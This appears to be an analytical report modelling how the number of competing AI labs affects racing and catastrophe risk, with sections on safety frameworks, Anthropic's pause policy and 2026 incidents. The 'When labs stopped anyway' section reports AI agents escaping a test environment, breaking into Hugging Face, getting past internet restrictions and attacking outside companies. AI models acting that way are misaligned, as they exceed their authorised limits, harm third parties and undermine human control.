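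Winning is worth (1 − a) − a, or 1 − 2a, to the winner on average. A little more speed makes a win more likely but also more dangerous, and the two effects together are worth 1 − 4a. A win also ends the race, so the lab gives up U, the value of still being in it. In equilibrium the two are equal:

1 − 4a = U, where U = ba(1 − (n + 1)a)/(1 + nba)

The table uses a total pool of 10, so b is 10/n. With a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the labs would reach AGI in two years on average if they spent the whole pool on speed. The last column doubles every lab's budget.

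| Labs | Share spent on speed, and risk of disaster if AGI arrives | Value of the race to each lab | Risk with every budget doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 0.42 | 11.6% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 0.12 | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 27.3% | −0.09 | 27.8% |
| 10 | 29.1% | −0.16 | 29.9% |

Here the critical number is three. With five labs, each expects to lose 0.09 by racing, but a lab that left would expect to lose about 0.18, because the other four would keep racing. Each additional lab also adds less risk than the one before, and going from one lab to two adds more risk than going from two to ten.

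The critical number of labs in this example is 2 plus the ratio of the prize to the loss. If the prize is worth twice the loss, the critical number is 4. If the loss is ten times the prize, it is 2.1, so a third lab is enough to make AGI a bad bet for all of them.

### Why extra money can help or harm

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. More resources also lower the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives if there are fewer firms than the critical number, but raise that risk if there are more. The last column of the table has the same change of sign.

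Extra money shortens the race. If the race has a positive value for a lab, a shorter race is worth more because the lab discounts the result less. Slowing down to be safer keeps the lab in this more valuable race, so it loses less by slowing down and puts a larger share of its budget into safety. If the race has a negative value, a shorter one is worse because the expected loss comes sooner. The lab then has more reason to win before a rival does, and it moves money towards speed.

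With five labs, the changes in the example are only a fraction of a percentage point. They also rest on the assumption that danger depends on the share of the budget spent on safety. If it depended on the amount instead, extra money would be more likely to help, since a richer lab could buy both more safety and more speed.

Cutting every lab's compute would delay AGI, but it could make each lab less careful if only two or three are competing. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain so that they can afford both safety and new capability. In the example, the risk is 27.3 per cent with five labs sharing the original pool and 21.4 per cent with two labs sharing twice as much money, though AGI would arrive sooner in the second case.

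Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, regulation of resources, binding commitments and a cautious public lab can each improve welfare in some circumstances. If a firm can convince its rivals that it will spend more on safety and go more slowly, they should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's model, described below, rivals respond much less to one lab's restraint.

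Creating a cautious public lab is the policy that bears most directly on whether another lab can help, because it adds a competitor. Suppose a government lab joins the five private labs in the example, with a budget equal to theirs combined, and spends a tenth of it on speed. The public lab wins about 27 per cent of the time and has a disaster risk of only 10 per cent, so the overall risk falls from 27 to 23 per cent. The private labs hardly change their behaviour, and AGI arrives sooner because the public money adds to existing spending.

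UChicago Harris also expects a public project to make private labs more cautious, which happens in the example if they share in its success. If a safe public win were worth half a prize to each private lab, they would cut their spending on speed from 27 to 24 per cent of their budgets, and the overall risk would fall to 20 per cent. A public lab that kept its results for one government's use might not have this effect.

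The budget model adds the number of firms to the original race, in which each firm chooses once. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead model two firms that watch each other and decide when to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which it would stop even if its rival's technology stayed frozen. They argue that the same reasoning covers more firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it and stop in turn, until the last firm also prefers to stop. But if firms learn only slowly that a rival has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium. So rational firms that can see each other clearly may race less than a model with a single decision implies.

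### An earlier model with the opposite result

A year earlier, one of the same economists had found that extra competitors make a race safer. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), players choose how much to restrict a technology. Fewer restrictions make it stronger, but beyond some unknown level it destroys everyone. Whether that happens depends only on the least restricted version. If everyone survives, the players compete for a prize, and stronger technology gives a better chance of winning it.

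Players choose the same level of restriction, because a player that is more careful than its rivals gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. The risk is worst with two players and falls as others join, provided that no player values the prize more than it fears the catastrophe. A small increase in strength is quite likely to decide the winner between two players, but probably not among ten. Each player's loss from a catastrophe stays about the same, because the player dies however many others die with it.

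Suppose the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, each player's chance of winning is proportional to the cube of its strength, and risk rises evenly as restrictions loosen. The probability of catastrophe is then 6.7 per cent with two players, 6.1 per cent with three and under 5 per cent with five. A single player would take no risk, so two are still more dangerous than one. These figures are for the safest equilibrium. It is also always an equilibrium for every player to drop all its restrictions, because a player whose rivals have done so gains nothing by keeping its own.

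In Polborn's model, the risk also depends on how much the players want to win, not just on how many there are. The player who wants the prize most sets the level of risk for everyone. Adding a third player who values winning as much as the first two lowers the risk from 6.7 to 6.1 per cent, but adding one who values it twice as much raises the risk to 11.1 per cent. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project, recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any chance of ending humanity. A player with that view would take no extra risk to win, but he would not change the risk in a race against someone willing to take it.

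The models differ mainly in who can cause the catastrophe and what safety costs. In Polborn's model, restrictions have no direct cost and every player releases a product, so the most reckless one affects the risk whether or not it wins. In the budget model, firms have to take money away from speed to be safe. Real labs resemble the budget model in that safety research uses limited staff and chips, but they resemble Polborn's in that several deploy powerful systems at once and any of them might cause a disaster. The claim that a fifth lab must make the others more reckless is therefore weaker than the claim that a second one does.

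### What one more month of delay is worth

Gan asks when a racing lab would accept one more month of delay. His model covers takeoff, the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N identical labs has its own compute. It puts 5 per cent into safety research, chooses what share to put into capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

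Hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs. The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard added up over the takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 per cent. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of every lab.

Delay gives safety researchers more time, and what they learn makes every later system less dangerous. But it also means more months of running systems that are already dangerous. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. When labs put half their compute into capability research, the extra knowledge removes 10.8 per cent a month and the extra exposure adds back 2.6 per cent, so V is a little over 8 per cent. If safety research produced no knowledge, V would be negative and even a single cautious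 lab would have no reason to slow down.

Whether a lab accepts a month of delay depends on how much it gains and loses by waiting. Each lab accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so when one lab waits a month, total hazard falls by V/N.

The lab also loses r, the monthly discount rate, because it gets its rewards a month later, and it loses some of its chance of winning. Every lab that survives is worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π, such as leadership of the market. A month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) measures how much arriving early matters. If the N labs are level, each wins with probability 1/N, and a month's delay lowers that by κ(N − 1)/N². As a share of the lab's expected value, B + Π/N, the resulting loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the whole industry's value.

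Setting the gain equal to the two losses gives

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N, so V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A lab accepts the extra month only if V is at least as high as the right-hand side, which Gan calls a hurdle. In his main case there are three labs, r is 0.25 per cent a month, κ is 0.075 and the prize is three times B, so π is 0.5. The hurdle is then 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month.

If one rule bound all the labs, they would accept a month of delay whenever V was at least 0.25 per cent, because none would lose its place by waiting and together they would take the whole reduction in hazard into account. The takeoff would last 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6 per cent instead of 75.

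Most of the three-lab hurdle comes from the prize, but the prize alone wouldn't make labs race this fast. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates gives three times the weight to every private reason for speed, including the prize. If labs competed for the prize but each counted all the danger its own research added, they would put 3.1 per cent of their compute into capability research and the risk would be 33 per cent. If speed didn't affect who won, they would put in 0.33 per cent and the risk would be 12 per cent.

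### Two, three, four and five labs

Gan then changes the number of labs and keeps r, κ, B and Π the same. Putting N = 5 into the formula gives the hurdle for five labs.

| Labs | π | Hurdle, % a month | Compute put into capability research | Takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
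| 5 | 0.38 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The third lab adds 22 percentage points to the risk and the fourth adds 6. The fifth adds nothing, because labs already use 95 per cent of their compute for capability research and the other 5 per cent stays in safety. The research share varies far more than the length of the takeoff, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a slow lab has much more of it by the later stages. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 per cent delays arrival only from 18 to about 22 months.

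A lab at the 95 per cent limit would serve no customers. Gan leaves revenue during the takeoff out of the labs' payoffs, so this costs them nothing in the model. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on customers and investors to pay for their compute, so they would stop well short of that limit. The figures for four and five labs are therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

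### How much the result depends on 75 per cent

Gan took the 75 per cent risk for three labs, along with the 18-month takeoff, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He then chose κ so that three racing labs would put exactly half their compute into capability research. The three-lab row of the table is therefore an assumption, and the model's contribution is how the other rows differ from it.

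He also tries a starting risk of 25 per cent and refits κ, which lowers the hurdle for three labs to 1.7 per cent. The same formula gives about 1.1 per cent for two labs and a little over 2 per cent for four, so each extra lab still makes the others less willing to wait. But the prize explains less of the haste, because without it labs would still put 5.2 per cent of their compute into capability research, compared with 0.33 per cent when the starting risk is 75 per cent.

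Surveys of AI researchers find median estimates of a 5 to 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, though these don't assume a full-speed takeoff. If the starting risk is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ fits, because discounting and the small share of the danger that each lab counts are enough to make three labs commit more than half their compute even without a prize.

Gan also varies the length of the takeoff, keeping κ at 0.075. In a takeoff of 12 months or less, three labs are already at the 95 per cent limit, so a fourth couldn't make them go any faster. In a 36-month takeoff they use 33 per cent, which leaves plenty of room to speed up. On these assumptions, an extra lab matters most if progress towards the most powerful systems is fairly slow.

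### Does a new lab add danger or share it?

In the main table, the industry's total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs, so each lab accounts for half of it in a two-lab race and a quarter in a four-lab race. This lets Gan isolate the effect of competition, but it also means that founding a fourth lab makes the other three labs' systems less dangerous, which is hard to believe.

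It also explains much of the result. A lab's own loss from a month's delay, r + κ(N − 1)π/N, is 2.5 per cent with two labs, 2.75 per cent with three and 2.66 per cent with four. The fourth lab slightly lowers the others' loss from waiting, because each has a smaller chance of winning. The hurdle still rises, but only because each lab counts a quarter of the danger instead of a third.

Gan therefore tries a version in which each lab's danger is fixed at a third of the three-lab total, however many labs there are. The condition becomes

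V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π

The hurdle is now about 7.5 per cent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three labs, each one can do less capability research as others join. In his calculations, the total risk still rises with every lab from one to five, because there are more dangerous systems. If every lab kept its research at 50 per cent, the risk would be 84 per cent with four labs and 90 per cent with five. The labs do slightly less than that, so the risks in this version are a little lower.

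In both versions, a third lab makes the first two hurry, but the versions differ on whether a fourth does. The fixed-danger version seems more realistic if each lab trains its own frontier model and any of those models could escape control. In that case, the main harm from another frontier lab comes from the system it builds, and regulators could reduce that harm by requiring the lab to take stricter precautions. If the danger comes mostly from one shared source, such as a method that all labs use, the other version fits better and the harm comes from the extra haste.

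### Where the new lab's resources come from

In Gan's model, each lab keeps its own compute when another arrives, which fits a new lab that brings new money into the field. In the budget model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the labs divide a fixed pool, which fits a new lab that takes staff and chips from the others. Real new labs do some of each. The fixed pool is the better description while chips are scarce, but Gan's assumption becomes more accurate once chipmakers have had time to expand.

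If the pool is fixed, a policy that stops a new lab returns its resources to the older ones, which then spend a larger share on safety. If the lab brings new compute, stopping it removes that compute as well. In Gan's fixed-danger version, stopping the lab also removes one source of catastrophe.

Neither 2026 model shows any effect from a new lab that takes a place another company would have filled anyway, because all the labs in these models are identical. Polborn's model allows labs to differ. In it, replacing a reckless lab with a careful one makes everyone safer only if the reckless lab would have been the most reckless in the field. If another lab is more reckless, the replacement changes nothing. A founder who claims to be crowding out a worse company would therefore have to show that it would have been the most reckless lab.

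Counting the newcomer as one more lab overstates its effect if it never catches up. Labs in Gan's model start even, but the neolabs are well behind. By his formula, a lab four years behind three evenly matched leaders would have about a 1 per cent chance of winning. The leaders would lose almost nothing by ignoring it, though it could still slow them a little by buying scarce chips.

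## Checking the models against how people and companies behave

Most race models assume that a competitor takes fewer precautions when it fears losing. One laboratory experiment tested this on people, and the companies' policies, releases and pauses offer a rougher test.

### Volunteers in a two-company race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment with 471 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. The main analysis covers 338 of them. Each participant ran an imaginary company against one other participant. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points,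 worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe rival earned 2.4 points in that round, and the rival earned 0.6. If both chose Unsafe they earned 2 each, and if both chose Safe they earned 1 each. But at the end of the race, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who always chose Unsafe, it was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

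Over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61 points each in the 10 per cent group, 27 in the 60 per cent group and 7 in the 90 per cent group. In the two riskier groups, both players would therefore do better if they both always chose Safe. But a player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe would lose the race and collect only about 5 points, so even at a 90 per cent risk, matching the rival would earn slightly more.

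From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Before collecting data, the researchers registered two predictions. They expected people to be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and they expected a person's appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. The 60 and 90 per cent groups differed by a negligible 0.03 standard deviations.

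The 10 per cent group differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. But the researchers added that group after seeing the first results, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two groups. When their regressions controlled for nationality, age, sex and risk appetite, the level of risk had no statistically significant effect.

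The clearest pattern was that people copied their rivals. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the regression, if the rival had just chosen it. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it 65 to 70 per cent of the time. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their registered predictions had failed, and the two players in a pair had been influencing each other since the first round, so the figures don't prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

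The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each full step that a player was behind went with 34 per cent higher odds of choosing Unsafe. (A full step is the gap created when only the rival chooses Unsafe in two rounds.) The p-value, the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if no real effect existed, was 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. It rose to 0.113 when the researchers left out each player's first-round choice. In their simpler regressions, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Players usually got ahead by choosing Unsafe, which makes it hard to separate the effect of position from that of habit. The experiment provides decent evidence that players respond to a rival's recklessness with their own, but only suggestive evidence that falling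 behind makes them reckless.

The researchers also built an evolutionary model with four kinds of player. Two always made the same choice, either Safe or Unsafe. The other two started with Safe or Unsafe and then copied their rival's last move. When selection is strong, meaning players respond strongly to what they earn, the best strategy is always playing Unsafe at a 10 per cent risk, starting Unsafe and then copying at 60 per cent, and starting Safe and then copying at 90 per cent. But the model fitted the volunteers best when players responded only weakly to their earnings, so it describes the general pattern better than it explains why any volunteer chose as they did.

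### What carries over to companies

All the races had two players, so the experiment cannot show directly whether a third or fifth competitor makes the others less careful. The copying result is relevant to that question only with an extra assumption. Suppose each rival independently chooses Unsafe 58 per cent of the time, the average in the experiment. A player with one rival would then see an Unsafe choice in 58 per cent of rounds, and a player with four rivals would see at least one in 97 per cent. A larger field would therefore keep people under nearly constant pressure if they respond to the most reckless rival they can see, but would make no difference if they respond to the typical rival.

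Players in the experiment also saw their rival's choice after each round. A lab can see when a rival releases a model and roughly how good it is, but it usually can't see which tests the rival skipped. If labs copy each other as the players did, they might therefore copy release dates more than precautions.

A setback in the game hurt only the winner, while a disaster at a real lab could hurt everybody, which would make carelessness more tempting for a company than for a volunteer. But companies also have to consider regulators, their reputations and staff who can resign, and a volunteer playing for £2 did not. So the size of the effect doesn't carry over to companies. The tendency to answer recklessness with recklessness may, and some labs have written a version of it into their policies.

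### Clauses for a careless rival

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines AI companies' safety frameworks. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025. At least six of them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred in some way to marginal risk compared with competitors. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what already exists. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a company can argue that lowering its own safeguards would add little risk.

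The clauses differ a good deal. OpenAI's April 2025 version lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with high or critical capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change won't meaningfully raise overall risk. It must then announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind may adjust its security if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta applies its critical threshold only if a disaster would not occur without that particular model. Microsoft compares its models with existing tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon compares its own with publicly available research and tools.

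The reasoning behind the clauses has some merit, since a bioweapons safeguard on one model does little good if a terrorist can use an equally capable model that lacks it. But a company would have to know how capable the rival's model is, how well its safeguards work and how the total risk would change, and Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge any of these reliably. Anthropic had trouble deciding whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. Misuse also stays constant only if bad actors know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. If each of two poorly controlled models has a 1 per cent chance of escaping control, having both roughly doubles the danger. Gan's fixed-danger model makes the same assumption.

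Williams and colleagues compare the practice to an airline asking to lower its standards because a competitor has had more deaths. They expect standards to fall either suddenly, when one company abandons them and the others follow, or slowly, as each company adds a small risk that looks acceptable by itself.

The number of labs matters because of how the companies worded these clauses. Under OpenAI's clause, a single careless developer is enough to meet the condition, so each additional lab at the relevant level of capability is another chance for that to happen. A careful newcomer cannot cancel the effect of a careless one. Microsoft's comparison includes labs that publish weights, even if they are well behind the leaders in other respects. None of these clauses names a competitor, and their existence doesn't show that any company has used them to loosen its rules.

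### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of this kind. The company promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which most readers took as a promise to pause if necessary. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026.

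The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. So by its own account, Anthropic was responding to something it expected its rivals to do. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost, an Indian news site, reported that Anthropic had also cited heightened competition to Business Insider, but neither account names a competitor.

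In a post explaining the new version, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons besides competition. It described the politics of regulation as hostile and said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that RAND's highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was not yet achievable. These reasons would have applied even if Anthropic had had only OpenAI as a rival, or no rivals at all.

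The change was also smaller than it looked. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the earlier policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. The new version kept the existing safeguards and weakened only future commitments. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return, whereas Anthropic added regular public reports on the risks of its models.

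Anthropic's new policy contains two promises to delay, and both are less likely to apply when there are more labs. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has a highly capable model, meaning one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also match or exceed its competitors' precautions, delaying if necessary, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If each rival had an 80 per cent chance of meeting that second standard, independently of the others, the chance that all of them met it would be 80 per cent with one rival, 51 per cent with three and 33 per cent with five.

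A neolab years from the frontier doesn't count towards either promise, because it has no highly capable model and won't have one soon. It would start to count as it caught up, and Anthropic would need strong evidence about its safety. SSI, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines were not among the thirteen organisations with a published framework in October 2025.

### A faster pace and a contested proof

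In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing new models about every four to six weeks, according to Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper. The lead can change just as fast. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place on 7 September 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed both later that month.

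Frequent releases don't prove that a lab is cutting corners, since a company can make many small changes and test each one. But they do leave less time to study each model. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models could help people with dangerous biology, and explained that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. The companies could also be hurrying to impress investors. Both filed preliminary papers for a share offering in June 2026, and each needs enormous investment to stay ahead. They could hurry for this reason even if neither feared the other, though investors presumably judge each company partly by comparing it with the other.

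The best-documented case of one lab reacting to another concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Nobody had been able to show whether their solutions always stay well behaved, and the question is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar reward. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year when they had a breakthrough on 15 August 2026. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of what happened next. On 1 September, the company heard rumours that two of the Millennium problems had been solved. Inspired by the rumours and by a sudden improvement in its internal model, it began working on all the open ones. About 88 hours after the first agents started, it had what it described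 as a solution.

OpenAI used around 10,000 agents, according to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*. Buckmaster published on the same day as OpenAI, 8 September, and apologised for the state of his papers, saying outside pressure had forced him to release them before they were ready. He also said that OpenAI had chosen this problem only after hearing of his work and had twice asked him to remove Alpöge as a co-author because of Alpöge's employer. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher he named, called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI denied any ties to the other research.

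Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* gives the rivalry more weight than OpenAI's own statement does. According to the article, OpenAI began the work after seeing rumours online that Anthropic had already succeeded, and people inside the company saw the result as a victory in a commercial race. OpenAI also says that a rumour about a rival helped to start the project, but it gives the improvement in its model as an equal cause.

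Anthropic wasn't running the project that OpenAI was trying to beat. Alpöge had worked in a personal capacity, with no involvement from either employer. As in the missile race of the late 1950s, the rival had no lead, but a rumour was enough for OpenAI to start thousands of agents within days. The case shows that rivalry can change what a lab works on and how soon, and Buckmaster's unfinished papers show that it can also make people publish too early. Neither shows that OpenAI dropped a safety test.

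### Which rivals the labs name

If new labs were making the leading labs hurry, one might expect the leading labs or people close to them to mention it. The table lists the rivals that appear in accounts of companies hurrying, loosening a rule or refusing to slow down alone.

| What happened | Rivals named | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six companies compared their safeguards with those of competitors, 2024–25 | Other frontier developers and publicly available models, with no company named | Williams and colleagues |
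| Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, February 2026 | "Competitors", with no company named | Anthropic; Semafor |
| OpenAI and Anthropic proposed a joint slowdown, June 2026 | Chinese labs and Google | Daily Sabah |
| OpenAI launched its effort on the Millennium problems, September 2026 | Anthropic | Hindustan Times |
| US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, September 2026 | China | Axios |
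| Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, racing each other | Axios |

The last two rows come from Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. When the accounts name a competitor, it is a close peer or China. No neolab appears in them, so they give no evidence that neolabs change how older labs test or release their models. The neolabs' known effect on the larger labs is on hiring.

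This fits the formal models, in which a competitor far behind barely affects the leaders, and FutureSearch's forecasts that the neolabs' first frontier models are years away. It is still weak evidence, because companies choose which rivals to mention. Naming China is useful in Washington, where the Trump administration has largely resisted binding regulation, while a leading lab has little to gain from saying publicly that a startup worries it. A neolab could also add to the pressure by competing for the same investors, even if nobody mentions it.

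Some critics doubt the companies' explanations. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, described the labs' talk of slowing down as marketing ahead of their share offerings. David Sacks, formerly the administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear and argues that it wants regulation to sideline competitors. If either is right, we can learn more about a company's audience than about its motives from the rivals it names. The mathematics case is stronger evidence, because OpenAI acted within days of hearing the rumour and admitted that the rumour had played a part.

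The Navier–Stokes episode also gives a reason not to dismiss the new labs completely. OpenAI responded to a report it couldn't check, about a success that wasn't Anthropic's. Even a false rumour that SSI, Ilya Sutskever's secretive company, had found a better way to train models could have a similar effect. The leaders would have to find the breakthrough plausible, which is easier with SSI than with most of the other new labs.

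### When labs stopped anyway

Several labs paused work in 2026 while a close rival carried on, so competition still left them some choice. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent got past its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

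After its agents attacked outside companies during tests, Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta delayed its Muse model, and Mark Zuckerberg cited safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

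Two weeks is between a third and a half of the usual gap between OpenAI's releases, a real disadvantage against a rival as close as Anthropic. Gan's model allows for such a pause, because an incident like the Hugging Face attack raises a lab's estimate of the value of a month's delay. OpenAI's pauses followed visible failures of its own systems, and its summer pause ended after a few weeks. On 1 September, four days after restarting its largest run, it set thousands of agents to work on the Millennium problems. So competition seems to leave labs room to stop after an accident, but there is less evidence that it leaves them room to stop before one.

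The September decisions are harder to interpret. On 12 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each agreed that development needed to slow, so OpenAI may have expected to lose less ground by shelving a release that month than it would have in the spring. It was also under public and political pressure after the attack. Either of these, or the model's test results, could explain the decision. Meta's delay is a little more informative because Meta was behind the leaders. If falling behind always made a company less careful, Meta should have hurried. But one delay can't settle the question, especially when the reason comes from the company itself.

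Labs may also copy each other's precautions. Anthropic claims that its 2023 policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies later added filters like its own to block bioweapons requests. The order of events fits, though Google DeepMind's framework came eight months later, in May 2024. But Anthropic is assessing its own influence, and companies facing the same new risks might have written similar policies anyway. Later adopters also had to prepare for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

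If imitation explains the frameworks, it may also explain the clauses that weaken them. Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks with some similar comparison to competitors in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. In its current policy, Anthropic tries to use imitation to strengthen safeguards instead. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, the company promises a significant effort to match it, but doesn't promise to delay a model to do so.

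## Tracing know-how that moves with staff and publications

Labs copy each other's technical methods as well as their policies, and hiring is one of the easiest ways to do it. Someone who leaves a frontier lab knows which experiments failed, and labs seldom publish failures. They know the training recipe, including the settings, the order of the steps and when to stop each one, and how the lab collects, filters and mixes its data. They have also learned engineering skills, such as how to tell early on that a training run on thousands of chips is going wrong.

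### Facts and skills

Some know-how consists of facts that would fit on a few pages, such as a training setting or a list of failed experiments, and any competent engineer could use them after reading them. Other know-how is skill, such as knowing what to do when a training run starts to go wrong, and people mostly learn it by working beside someone who already has it. When a researcher moves to a new lab, both labs have the facts, but the old lab loses the researcher's skill. The new lab gains roughly as much skill as the old one loses, until the researcher has taught it to others.

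A recruit who remembers which experiments failed at their last lab can save a new employer weeks of work. Suppose ten methods look promising, only one works, and each takes three weeks to test. A lab that tries them in random order needs 5.5 tests on average, or 16.5 weeks. If a recruit remembers six of the failures, four methods remain, and finding the right one takes 7.5 weeks on average. The recruit saves the lab nine weeks without taking any files. But a lab with enough chips could test all ten at once and finish in three weeks, so the recruit's memory would save it compute but no time.

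### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and other developers then built similar ones. In 2022 Ben Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months, although it didn't publish a paper on it for another year. Meta took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3. Its final training run cost about $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3's, mainly because chips had improved and more of the methods and software were public.

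DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips. According to Cottier, they learned only from OpenAI's results that such models were so useful and that larger ones would be predictably better. He thinks that without the papers, another developer would have taken about six months to find this out, with a range of one to 18 months.

Weaker developers faced different obstacles, the largest being access to compute, followed by hiring people with the right experience. Data was comparatively cheap, and most of the important ideas were public. Cottier estimates that a developer with $2 million for compute would have needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had, but that with $10 million, about four people with two years' combined experience of training large models would have been enough. A richer developer could therefore manage with a good deal less skill because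 it could afford more failed runs.

Unwritten skill seems to matter more than written knowledge for reaching the frontier, but chips matter more than either. Two recent cases are consistent with this. xAI has plenty of chips but has lost all of Musk's co-founders, and it trails the leaders. The best-funded neolabs have some of the most accomplished researchers in the field but far fewer chips, and FutureSearch expects them to need years to catch up. The comparison is imperfect because xAI started earlier and still employs many good engineers.

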